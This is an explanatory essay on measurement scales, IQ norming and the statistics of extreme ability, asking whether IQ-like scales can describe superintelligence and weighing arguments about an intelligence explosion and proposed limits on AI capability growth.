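# Extending human ability scales to superhuman intelligence

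## What does an IQ score say, and what kind of scale is it on?

An intelligence quotient (IQ) is a score from a set of standardised mental tests. Test publishers set the scale so that the average person of a given age scores 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Unlike a weight in kilograms, the score gives a person's standing among other people. The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Whether higher numbers on the IQ scale could meaningfully describe such a system depends on how psychologists produce the score and what kind of scale results.

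### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

From 1932 to 1940, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated whether anyone can measure a human sensation, such as the loudness of a tone. Its 19 members never agreed, mainly because they meant different things by "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed that any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule should count as measurement, and that the question should then be what kind it is. The kind depends on which changes one can make to the numbers while they still serve their purpose. Statisticians now call these changes admissible or permissible transformations, the terms used in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996).

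The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. A mineral gets a higher number than any mineral it can scratch, so on the familiar ten-step scale talc has 1, corundum 9 and diamond 10. If diamond were renumbered 1,000, the scale would still show correctly which minerals scratch which. The same is true after any order-preserving transformation, meaning any relabelling that keeps every higher score higher. But averages on an ordinal scale depend on the arbitrary choice of numbers. For example, two minerals with hardness 5 and 6 have a higher average than two with hardness 1 and 9 (5.5 against 5). Squaring every number keeps the minerals in the same order, but the averages become 30.5 and 41, so the second pair now has the higher average. Medians and percentiles avoid this problem because they use only order.

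On an interval scale, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature in Celsius is the standard example. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the steps remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. The permissible transformations all have the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive, so they can change the size of the unit and move the zero. Squaring the readings is not permissible because it would make equal differences unequal. Because the zero is only a convention, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, and the ratio of the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit is 1.36.

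A ratio scale is an interval scale with a true zero. Length, weight and the number of eggs in a box are on ratio scales. You can only rescale these measurements by multiplying by a constant, x′ = ax, as in converting inches to centimetres, so "twice as long" means the same thing before and after.

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, describing them as attempts to approximate interval scales. Psychologists still use them to compute averages and standard deviations (the standard deviation, or SD, is the usual measure of spread, roughly a typical distance from the average). Stevens thought this was improper, strictly speaking, but saw no point in banning it because it often gives fruitful results. He warned that the results are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Some statisticians dislike his whole classification of scales. Velleman and Wilkinson, in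 *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore both the early objections to it and decades of later work on data analysis. The dispute is largely about whether the type of scale should determine which statistics are used. One can accept the narrower point, that the order of scores alone doesn't determine the distances between them, without taking a side.

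### From mental age to rank

The first IQs were quotients. The German psychologist William Stern suggested dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age, and Lewis Terman's Stanford–Binet test of 1916 was the first mental test to report the result, according to the encyclopedia entry *Terman, Lewis Madison*. Mental age is the age whose typical performance the child matches. An eight-year-old who does as well as a typical ten-year-old has a ratio IQ of 10/8 × 100 = 125.

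The formula doesn't work for adults. Raw scores climb through childhood, peak in early adulthood and then decline, so a forty-year-old who performs like a typical twenty-year-old would get an IQ of 50. There is also no age at which the typical person performs like a brilliant adult, so testers would have to invent a mental age for such a person.

The quotient also has no fixed spread. Every IQ test has a norm sample, the group of people whose results determine what each raw score is worth. In the norm sample of the 1937 Stanford–Binet, about 1.3 percent of the young people had a ratio IQ of 140 or more, but the formula did not guarantee the same share at every age or on another test. Despite its name, the ratio IQ is not on a ratio scale of ability. Years of life have a true zero, but no test establishes that a typical ten-year-old has twice the ability of a typical five-year-old.

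David Wechsler's 1939 test popularised the replacement, the deviation IQ. It measures how many SDs a person scores from the average for their age group, rather than dividing by age. Most tests today use 15 points per SD. A score of 140 now marks roughly the top 0.4 percent at any age because publishers construct the scale that way.

### How a raw score becomes an IQ

To set norms for the WAIS-5, the current Wechsler test for adults, its publisher tested 2,020 people aged 16 to 90 between February 2023 and January 2024 (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024, *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*). The sample closely matched US census figures on age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. Each age band up to 69 had 180 people, and each older band had 100.

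From there the textbook procedure runs as follows. Within an age band, the publisher ranks the raw scores and turns each rank into a percentile, the percentage of the band that scored lower. The next step is to find the place of that percentile on the normal curve, the symmetrical bell-shaped curve that describes adult height fairly well. That place, z, is a number of SDs above or below the middle. In symbols, z = Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the percentile as a fraction and Φ(z) is the share of the normal curve that lies below z. The reported score is then

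IQ = 100 + 15z.

Someone at the 50th percentile is in the middle of the curve, so z is 0 and the score is 100. At the 84th percentile z is very nearly 1, which gives a score of 115. At the 99.9th percentile z is 3.09, which gives 100 + 46.35, or about 146. The same gain in points can correspond to very different shares of the population. Moving from 100 to 115 means overtaking 34 percent of the population, while moving from the 98th percentile to the 99.9th also adds about 15 points but means overtaking fewer than 2 percent. This stretching comes from the normal curve, not from anything in the test answers.

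Ranking alone is of little use near the top, because samples include too few people there. Only two people in a sample of 2,020 are above the 99.9th percentile, and an age band of 180 is too small to include any. *Continuous norming of psychometric tests* (Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary, 2019) describes an alternative introduced with the Wechsler adult test in 1981. The publisher computes the mean and SD of the raw scores in each age group, fits smooth curves through them across all ages, and reads each person's position off a normal curve with the fitted mean and SD. This method needs fewer people, but it assumes that raw scores follow a normal curve at every age, and often they do not. When Lenhard and colleagues tried more flexible versions on their own reading and vocabulary tests, the fitted curves departed from the data at the lowest and highest raw scores, so such norms are most likely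 to be wrong for extreme scores.

### Where the bell shape comes from

IQ scores form a bell curve mostly because of how they are calculated, though people sometimes take the shape for a discovery about intelligence. Suppose five people take a test and score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. If each is placed in the middle of their fifth of the group, they fall at the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles, and the bell curve assigns those percentiles IQs of 81, 92, 100, 108 and 119. If they had instead scored 10, 11, 12, 13 and 400, their ranks would be the same, so their IQs would be too, and the top scorer would still lead the next person by 11 points.

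Better raw data do not help, because ranking discards the extra information. *Reliability and validity of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based neuropsychological assessment* describes the same conversion for a battery of online tests, in which some of the raw results are completion times. Time is on a ratio scale, so forty seconds is twice as long as twenty, but the converted score retains only the order of the test-takers from fastest to slowest.

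*The GRoNC* (Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban, 2025), a set of guidelines for reporting test norms, classes this conversion among those that enforce the shape of a distribution. Some tests instead use a linear rescaling, which leaves a lopsided set of raw scores lopsided. More important here, the guidelines state that no transformation can raise the level of measurement. One more correct answer may mean one more easy question or one more very hard one, so a count of correct answers is normally only an ordinal measure of ability. An IQ derived from that count is also ordinal unless someone can show otherwise, for instance with one of the statistical test models that some researchers say yield an interval scale.

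Raw scores are weak evidence that ability is normally distributed, because their distribution depends on how hard the questions are. The same people would cluster near full marks on an easy test and near zero on a hard one. Lenhard and colleagues note that test makers usually assume the underlying ability is normally distributed. That may be roughly true for most people, but normalised scores cannot confirm it, because they would have the same distribution even if it were false.

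### Fixed norms and re-norming

An IQ score depends on both a person's test performance and the group they are compared with, and comparison groups change. With fixed norms, a scorer compares a newcomer with the original norm sample without adding the newcomer to it. Re-norming recomputes all scores after the population has changed, which by definition returns the average to 100.

The Flynn effect is the long rise in test performance from one generation to the next. In the United States it ran at about 3 IQ points a decade for most of the twentieth century. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) shows the effects of fixed norms and re-norming in a single group of 1,187 twins from around Louisville, Kentucky, who took Wechsler's test for children at ages from 7 to 15. The testing ran from 1957 to 1999 and used three versions of the test. On any one version, with its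 norms fixed, children born a decade later scored about 3 points higher. When a new version came in, scores fell, by nearly 11 points on average over the two changes of version, because the test had been re-normed and not because the children had become less able.

The gains also differed by subtest. Scores on Coding, which tests how quickly people copy symbols, rose by the equivalent of 5.2 IQ points a decade, while vocabulary scores showed no significant rise. The size of the overall IQ gain therefore depends partly on which subtests go into the total.

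More recently the effect has weakened, and in places it has reversed. The review *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* collects studies showing that test scores in Denmark, Finland and Norway rose for years and then declined. Winter and colleagues compared the average scores of 186 American adults on the WAIS-5 and its predecessor, whose norms date from 2007 and 2008. The difference implied a rise of just 1.2 points a decade. A comparison of the WAIS-5 with the children's test in 98 sixteen-year-olds gave the same figure. Both samples are small, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

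American guidelines for diagnosing intellectual disability call for subtracting 0.3 points from a score for every year of the norms' age. In 2002 the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability, so a correction of a few points can decide whether a prisoner may be executed. The right choice of norms depends on the purpose. A historian of test performance needs fixed norms, while a clinician comparing a patient with people alive today needs recent ones.

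### A mind above every human

Suppose a superintelligent system takes such a test and scores higher than everyone in the fixed human sample used to norm the test. Then 100 percent of the sample is below the system, but no finite z has 100 percent of the normal curve below it, so the formula 100 + 15z gives no number.

Test makers already face a small version of this difficulty when they score the best person in a sample, and they resolve it by convention. The Rankit method, one of several that Timmerman and colleagues list, divides the percentile range into equal steps, one per person, and puts the top scorer in the middle of the last step. The best of 180 people is then at the 99.72th percentile and gets an IQ of 142, while the best of 2,020 is at the 99.975th and gets 152. The 10-point difference comes entirely from the sample size. Each score would be the same whether the top scorer barely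 beat the runner-up or solved problems that nobody else could begin.

On this basis, a psychologist could give the machine a score of 152. They could also give it a higher score by ranking it against everyone alive, or use one of the scores above 200 found in popular discussion. Each choice needs a justification from outside the norming procedure. What score, if any, should a mind more intelligent than every human receive, and what evidence could show that one score is more accurate than another?

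## Which claims about superintelligence need more than a ranking?

Some claims about a superintelligent system need only a ranking, which IQ tests supply. Others need distances between scores, and some also need a true zero. These differences are easy to miss because "far beyond" and "much smarter" sound like ordinary comparisons.

### The invariance test

A ranking fixes only the order of scores, so transforming the scores in any way that preserves their order leaves the ranking unchanged. A claim about the scores therefore needs more than a ranking if even one such transformation would make it false.

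Suppose a median person scores 0 on a test, the best person scores 4 and an AI scores 6. The AI's lead over the best person is 2 and the gap between the two people is 4, so the AI looks only a little beyond the human range. Replacing each score x with 2^x gives 1, 16 and 64. The order is unchanged, but the AI's lead is now 48 and the gap between the two people is 15, which makes the AI look far beyond the human range. Any three increasing numbers would fit the ranking equally well, so the AI's lead could be any positive multiple of the gap between the two people.

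Testing more people doesn't show how far the AI is above the best person. With a million test-takers, about half would score between the median person and the best person, and none would score between the best person and the AI. These counts don't measure how large either gap is.

A claim that fails the test may still be true. The AI may be far beyond the best person, but showing this requires evidence other than the order of the scores. The table sorts some typical claims.

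| Claim | Scale it needs | Change of numbers that can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is above every human | Ordinal | None that keeps the order |
| The AI is further above Einstein than Einstein is above a village idiot | Interval | Replacing x by 2^x |
| AI gains the same amount of ability every year | Interval | Replacing x by 2^x |
| The AI is ten times smarter than a person | Ratio | Adding 100 to every score |
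| AI ability grows by 10 percent a year | Ratio | Adding 100 to every score |

Even if IQ were an interval scale, it could not support a claim like "ten times smarter", because the ratio between two scores depends on the average and SD that test publishers chose. Someone with an IQ of 140 scores 1.4 times the average. If publishers had set the average at 500 and the SD at 100, the same person would score 767, or 1.53 times the average.

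### Definitions that need distances

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence contains both kinds of claim. A system "exceeds" human performance if it ranks higher, but it "greatly exceeds" human performance only if it is higher by a large amount. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the two ideas separate names. AI+ is artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which requires only a ranking. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, so applying the definition requires comparing the sizes of two gaps.

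According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, a 2026 US bill would count an AI as superintelligent if it surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or if it can destroy or disempower humanity. The first condition requires only a ranking within each field, although someone still has to decide what counts as a field.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines artificial superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the median person in the example above stands in for the median professional, the threshold is 4 + 2 × 4 = 12, and the AI's score of 6 falls short. Rescaling the scores to 2^x raises the threshold to 16 + 2 × 15 = 46 and the AI's score to 64, so the same AI qualifies. The definition therefore gives a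 definite answer only after someone has chosen a measure for each task and justified its units.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that AI seems to gain about one SD of IQ a year, which he offered as an impression, not a scientific finding. Within the human range, we can read this as a claim about rank. A system that starts at the average would pass the 84th percentile after one year, the 98th after two and the 99.9th after three. After seven years it would have an IQ of 205, and the normal curve predicts that nobody alive scores that high. After that there are no more people to overtake, so "another SD" must mean a distance that a ranking of people can't provide.

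### Einstein and the village idiot

The best-known claim about distances comes from the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that in everyday life people picture intelligence as a line with a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a broader line that also included mice and chimpanzees, he says, the village idiot and Einstein would be almost at the same point. Some people infer from this that AI will take a long time to reach the village idiot and then pass Einstein very soon afterwards.

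*The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, replies that the human range looks large compared with the space below it, at least when measured by performance on tasks people care about. For most tasks, human performance extends down to complete inability. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

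Each of these figures has its own unit, and the choice of unit affects the answer. AI Impacts notes that the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres, but four times as fast over a mile. Even though speed is on a ratio scale, the gap between two runners depends on the distance chosen. Intelligence can be measured on many more tasks, and most of them lack a unit as good as metres per second. AI Impacts concedes that it has no general measure that is meaningful across possible minds, and relies on an "intuitive spectrum" of performance.

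The two sides may also be measuring different things. One argument for Yudkowsky's picture is that human brains are nearly identical to one another compared with the brains of other animals, so it should take little extra engineering to get from a mediocre mind to a brilliant one. But the engineering effort could be small even if the difference in performance is large. AI Impacts also doubts the inference, because harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation, much as breaking a random part can make a machine worse even if the machine was hard to design and is hard to improve. Differences between people would therefore exist whether or not intelligence is hard to engineer, so they are weak evidence of how fast AI will progress.

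Effort, at least, can be measured, for example in years of work. Chess programs took roughly 40 years to improve from a rating of 1300 to 2800, the level of a world champion. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range, and draughts programs took about 40 years to go from the level of a respectable amateur to that of the best players. These times count against the forecast that AI always crosses the human range quickly. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because they come mostly from board games and from programs built for a single game, as AI Impacts partly acknowledges. They also depend on how many people were working on the problem and how fast computers were improving, so they don't show how far apart the village idiot and Einstein are in ability.

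### When averages can be trusted

Researchers usually compare averages rather than one AI with one person, and relabelling can reverse the order of two averages, as it did with the hardness of minerals. For example, suppose two pupils in one group score 1 and 5, and two in another score 2 and 3. The first group has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Taking the natural logarithm of every score keeps all four pupils in the same order, but the averages become 0.80 and 0.90, which puts the second group ahead. Logarithms shrink the distance between 3 and 5 relative to the distance between 1 and 2, so the first group's high score no longer makes up for its low one.

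*The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) shows how much the choice of scale can matter in real data. It applied transformations to American children's reading scores that changed the spacing between scores but kept their order. On the published scales, the average gap between Black and white pupils grew during the first years of school. In one of two national surveys, plausible transformations of the same scores reversed that growth, and in the other they greatly reduced it.

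The exception is when one group is ahead at every percentile, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. That group's average stays ahead under every order-preserving transformation. If the groups are the same size, we can pair their members by rank, lowest with lowest and so on up. The first group's member has the higher score in every pair, and an order-preserving transformation keeps it higher, so the group's average stays higher too. For example, the scores {2, 5} have a higher average than {1, 3} on any scale that preserves order, because 2 is above 1 and 5 is above 3.

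The same reasoning applies to an AI with uneven abilities. Suppose an AI scores 1 and 5 on two tasks, and a person scores 2 and 3 on the same tasks. Whether the AI is better "on average" depends on the scale. An AI that beats every person on every task has a higher average than any person on any choice of scale, but the size of its lead, and whether that lead is growing, still depend on the scale.

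### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

Growth matters most in the theory of an intelligence explosion. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than humans at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better machine, which could do the same. Chalmers formalized this argument, at first assuming that some measure assigns an intelligence value to every system.

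In Chalmers's argument, AI₀ creates the first AI+, AI₁, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each system then creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ, unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention stops it. After enough generations, the result is AI++. Chalmers bases the repeated step on a proportionality thesis, the thesis that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

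"Proportionate" is a term for ratio scales. Five generations of machines might have intelligence values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so that each machine is twice as intelligent as its maker and the sequence has no upper limit. Without a ratio scale, these values can be replaced by any others that keep the machines in the same order. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is steady growth with no explosion. Replacing each original value x with x/(1 + x) gives 0.50, 0.67, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94, and the gains shrink towards zero because no value can reach 1.

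Chalmers writes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He also notes that steps of size δ might never add up to the distance between AI+ and AI++, however many there are. This problem does not arise if δ is a ratio and AI++ is defined as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. With gains of 10 percent per generation, reaching that multiple takes 49 generations.

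He answers the problem of rescaling by allowing only measures that agree well enough with people's intuitive idea of intelligence. That rules out perverse scales, but it relies heavily on intuition. People have some feeling for the difference between a dull student and a bright one, but it is much less clear that they can reliably intuit whether the seventh machine in a series improved on the sixth by as much as the sixth improved on the fifth.

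Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It assumes a capacity G, such as programming ability, that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with twice as much G as another can create systems with at least twice as much G as the other can. It also assumes that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in a capacity H that people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. This version avoids the worry that "intelligence" names no single thing. But it still needs a scale with a true zero, because "twice as much programming ability" requires one just as "twice as intelligent" does.

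The link from G to H needs much less. Suppose we ask whether the series of machines will ever include one that can solve a given scientific problem. The answer is the same on every scale, because it depends only on whether some machine gets past a fixed point. But a ranking alone can't show that one will. Each machine can be better than the last while the whole series stays below that point, just as the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, ... never reaches 1. An argument that some machine will get past the point has to rule this out, and Chalmers's does so with the proportionality thesis.

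### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come near the human level, but disputes the assumption about growth. He distinguishes relative growth, where going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, where it counts the same as going from 2 to 3. Measuring relative growth requires a ratio scale, and measuring absolute growth requires an interval scale.

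Exponential growth can be slow. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Many accounts of an intelligence explosion therefore assume faster growth. In one of Bostrom's models, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. After 17.9 months the system is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and the curve has no finite value at month 18. Thorstad compares such models with a well-known 1960 forecast that extrapolated world population growth to an infinite population by 2026. The forecasters were wrong to assume that a period of fast growth would continue, but their scale was sound because population is a count.

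Several of Thorstad's reasons for doubt rest on quantities that have a true zero. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and companies made up for it with far more money and staff. Thorstad concludes that good ideas become harder to find in almost any field, including the design of AI. He adds that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. For example, eliminating nine tenths of an algorithm's running time would make it only ten times faster.

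These trends do not depend on how anyone scales intelligence, but they don't settle whether progress will accelerate. Progress can accelerate even as productivity per researcher falls if research effort grows fast enough, and AI systems that do research would add to that effort. As Thorstad acknowledges, some models that predict explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

Another of his arguments is more vulnerable to the invariance test. He observes that exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains in performance, for example in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. But each 400 points of Elo multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows exponential gains, and the odds of winning are one candidate. Game results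 can't establish whether ratings or odds are closer to "intelligence", so this argument against explosive growth depends on the choice of scale, just as arguments for it can.

Thorstad is more convincing when he asks what the numbers mean. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He argues that anyone who accepts that figure must say in what sense it is true, and then show that intelligence in that sense brings the powers people expect of a superintelligence.

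Thorstad also rejects Chalmers's example for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers suggests that a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about later stages. He also questions whether the difference was small, since Turing's achievements might equally show that his design ability was far above average. We can't decide between these two descriptions without a scale of design ability.

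Defenders of the theory can reply by describing growth in a quantity other than intelligence that is measured on a ratio scale, such as the amount of research AI systems complete, the time they take to finish a project or the cost of a result. The claim that AI will do a hundred times as much research as all human scientists together has a definite meaning, and it would describe an enormous change even if nobody could say how intelligent the systems were. However, the theory of superintelligence is mostly about work that no human could do, which is different from a hundred times more work of the present quality.

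### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

American legislators now face the same problem in practice. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation set limits that developers must keep within. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the draft as allowing "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used to build the most advanced models. Resources such as computing operations are easy to count, but measuring a rate of growth in capabilities requires at least an interval scale, because a regulator has to know whether this year's gain was larger than last year's.

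One candidate measure is pretraining loss, which is how well a language model predicts text before any further training. Lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Jared Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. These limits need only a ranking, because a company only has to know whether a model has passed them. A limit on the speed of improvement would need more, because it depends on the size of each improvement. Researchers often express loss as perplexity, which is its exponential. Suppose a company lowers its loss from 3 to 2 and then, in the same amount of time, from 2 to 1. The two improvements are equal in loss, but perplexity falls from 20.1 to 7.4 and then to 2.7,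 so the second improvement is much smaller. Whether the company kept to a constant speed would depend on which measure the rule used.

Two measures can even disagree about which model is more capable. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 ranks above its o3 model on loss, where lower is better, with 0.876 against 0.902. But o3 is well ahead on the index, with 149 against 137, mainly because it had much more training at a later stage, which loss does not capture. Rescaling either measure cannot remove this conflict, because rescaling never changes the order of the models. A regulator would have to decide which capabilities the law covers before asking how fast they are growing.

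Other proposals don't require measuring distances between levels of intelligence. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026) defines pacing as influencing when developers build AI above a specified level of capability, which requires only a capability threshold and dates. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has asked Congress to stop developers for 60 to 90 days from using their frontier models to train new ones, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). A rule stated in days needs no scale of intelligence, but it sets the same wait after a small advance as after a large one.

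### A scale made of percentiles

Thresholds need definitions, and *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a set. It grades AI systems by how they compare with people, separately for narrow tasks and for a wide range of tasks. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system at least the 90th, and a "virtuoso" system at least the 99th. A "superhuman" system, the top level, outperforms all humans.

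For any one task, these levels pass the invariance test, because relabelling the scores doesn't change anyone's percentile. The levels also aren't presented as equal steps. But the scale stops where superintelligence begins, so it can't distinguish between superhuman systems. A chess program slightly stronger than the world champion belongs in the top level for its task, and so does one that wins every game against that program. Researchers could add further levels by ranking machines against each other, with each new level reserved for systems that beat everything in the level below. This would extend the order as far as machines improve, but the number of levels between a machine and the best human would depend on how many machines people happened to build in between.

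## Does the normal curve hold for the rarest human abilities?

The normal curve implies that about one person in a billion has an IQ above 190. People use such figures to judge how capable a machine would have to be to surpass the best human mind. Nobody has tested a billion people, so the figures rest on the assumption that a curve that roughly fits ordinary people also fits the rarest ones.

### Many small causes

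The main argument for the normal curve is the central limit theorem. The sum of many independent contributions, none of them large compared with the total, is approximately normally distributed, whatever the distributions of the individual contributions. Intelligence seems a good candidate because thousands of genetic variants affect test scores, nearly all by tiny amounts.

Tossing 100 fair coins is a simple model in which each head is a favourable cause that adds one point. The average is 50 heads and the SD is 5. The chance of getting 60 or more heads, at least 2 SDs above the average, is 2.8 percent. The normal curve gives 2.9 percent if we start counting at 59.5, because heads come in whole numbers.

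The agreement disappears far from the middle. The normal curve overestimates the chance of 100 heads by a factor of more than 20 million, and it assigns some probability to totals above 100, which are impossible. The true tail is thinner than the normal one here, but it can be much thicker with other kinds of causes.

This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the absolute error becomes small. The Berry–Esseen theorem limits that error. With 10,000 causes like these coins, the share of people above any given level is within about half a percentage point of the normal figure. That is very accurate near the middle, where the share is about 50 percent. At +6 SD, the normal figure is one in a billion, but a true figure of one in 250 would still be within the limit.

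Simply adding measurements together also produces bell curves. *The Myth of the Bell Curve* describes how the Victorian scientist Francis Galton measured people's height, weight, grip, eyesight and other traits, each of which followed the normal curve only approximately. When he put the traits on a common scale and averaged them for each person, the averages fitted the curve very well, as one would expect from averaging largely unrelated numbers. An IQ is also a total over several subtests. The subtests are correlated, so the total reflects more than noise, but its bell shape is still weak evidence that a single underlying ability has the same shape.

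### Causes that multiply or act together

The causes of an ability may multiply instead of adding. A person might need a good memory, quick processing and steady attention all at once, so a serious weakness in one spoils the result however good the others are.

Suppose each head multiplies a person's ability by 1.05 and each tail divides it by 1.05. Someone with 50 heads is at the median. Someone with 60 heads has 20 more heads than tails, so their ability is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times the median. With 70 heads it is about 7 times the median, and with 80 heads about 19 times. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the central limit theorem now applies to the logarithm of ability. A quantity whose logarithm follows a normal curve has a lognormal distribution, with most people bunched at the low end and a long tail of high values.

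We can't tell from IQ scores which model is right, because both models rank people in the same order, by how many of their coin flips came up heads. The same people's abilities can be normally distributed on one scale and lognormally distributed on another, so the two descriptions conflict only if there is an independent reason to prefer one scale.

The causes may also not be independent. People tend to have children with partners of similar intelligence, so favourable genetic variants occur together more often than they would by chance. A weak correlation like this mostly widens the curve. But a single cause that influences many others, possibly a rare gene with a large effect, can change the shape of the tail while leaving the middle almost unchanged. If everyone tossed 100 coins, and one person in 1,000 had coins that landed heads 60 percent of the time, the share of people with 60 or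 more heads would rise only from 2.84 to 2.90 percent, while totals of 80 or more would become about 30 times as common.

The statistician Karl Pearson considered this possibility early. *Destruction of the Normal Paradign* recounts that in 1895 he described a lopsided curve of unlimited range, called Type IV. He suggested that it appeared so often in measurements of animals because the contributing causes depended on one another.

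### Two curves that part in the tail

The logistic curve is also symmetrical and bell-shaped. With the same average and SD as the normal curve, it puts 1/(1 + e^(πz/√3)) of people more than z SDs above the average. The table compares the two curves, extending the IQ scale at 15 points per SD.

| IQ | SDs above average | Normal curve, people per million | Logistic curve, people per million | Logistic divided by normal |
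|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 22,750 (2.3%) | 25,900 (2.6%) | 1.1 |
| 145 | 3 | 1,350 | 4,310 | 3.2 |
| 160 | 4 | 32 | 706 | 22 |
| 175 | 5 | 0.29 | 115 | 400 |
| 190 | 6 | 0.001 | 19 | 19,000 |

The gap widens so quickly because the normal tail shrinks by a larger factor with each further SD. The number of people falls by a factor of 110 between +4 and +5 SD, and by a factor of 290 between +5 and +6. In the logistic tail, the factor stays at about six. Among 8 billion people, the normal curve puts about 8 above an IQ of 190 (+6 SD), and the logistic curve puts about 150,000 there.

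A norm sample is too small to show whether the normal curve holds for the rarest abilities. In a sample of 2,200, the normal curve predicts about three people above +3 SD and gives a 93 percent chance that nobody is above +4. The logistic curve predicts nine or ten people above +3 and one or two above +4. With unprocessed scores on an agreed scale, a researcher could probably tell these two particular curves apart from the counts above +3 and the shape of the middle of the distribution. But test publishers set norms separately for each age, and in an age band of 200 people neither curve predicts even one person above +3. If the publisher then converts ranks to a normal curve, any difference in shape disappears from the scores.

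Even a researcher with perfect data on 2,200 people would learn almost nothing about whether the normal curve holds at +6 SD. If a population followed the curve except for an extra 20 people per million at that level, the sample would include one of them only about 4 percent of the time. Under the normal curve, a researcher would have to test about 316,000 people to expect ten above +4 SD, and 10 billion, more than everyone alive, to expect ten above +6 SD.

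### Ceilings and extended norms

Most tests can't measure the far tail. A test's ceiling is the level above which it can't distinguish between test takers. Two children who answer every question correctly get the same score, even if one could have answered far harder questions. Subtest scores on the Wechsler tests have an average of 10 and an SD of 3, and they stop at 19, which is +3 SD. The overall IQ score normally stops at 160.

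Scores close to the ceiling are also less reliable. Only a few hard questions separate them, so a careless slip or a lucky guess can change a score by several points. Luck raises the highest scores on average, because people who do exceptionally well are more likely to have had a good day than a bad one. If the correlation between two sittings of a test is 0.95, people who score 160 at the first sitting will average about 157 at the second. Three points matter a lot this far above the average, because the normal curve puts 32 people per million above 160 and 72 per million above 157.

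Some publishers issue extended norms for children who reach a test's ceiling. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) describes a set for the WISC-V, the current Wechsler test for children. Pearson, the publisher, developed the set after requests from the National Association for Gifted Children. Psychologists can use it when a child scores the maximum of 19 on at least one subtest.

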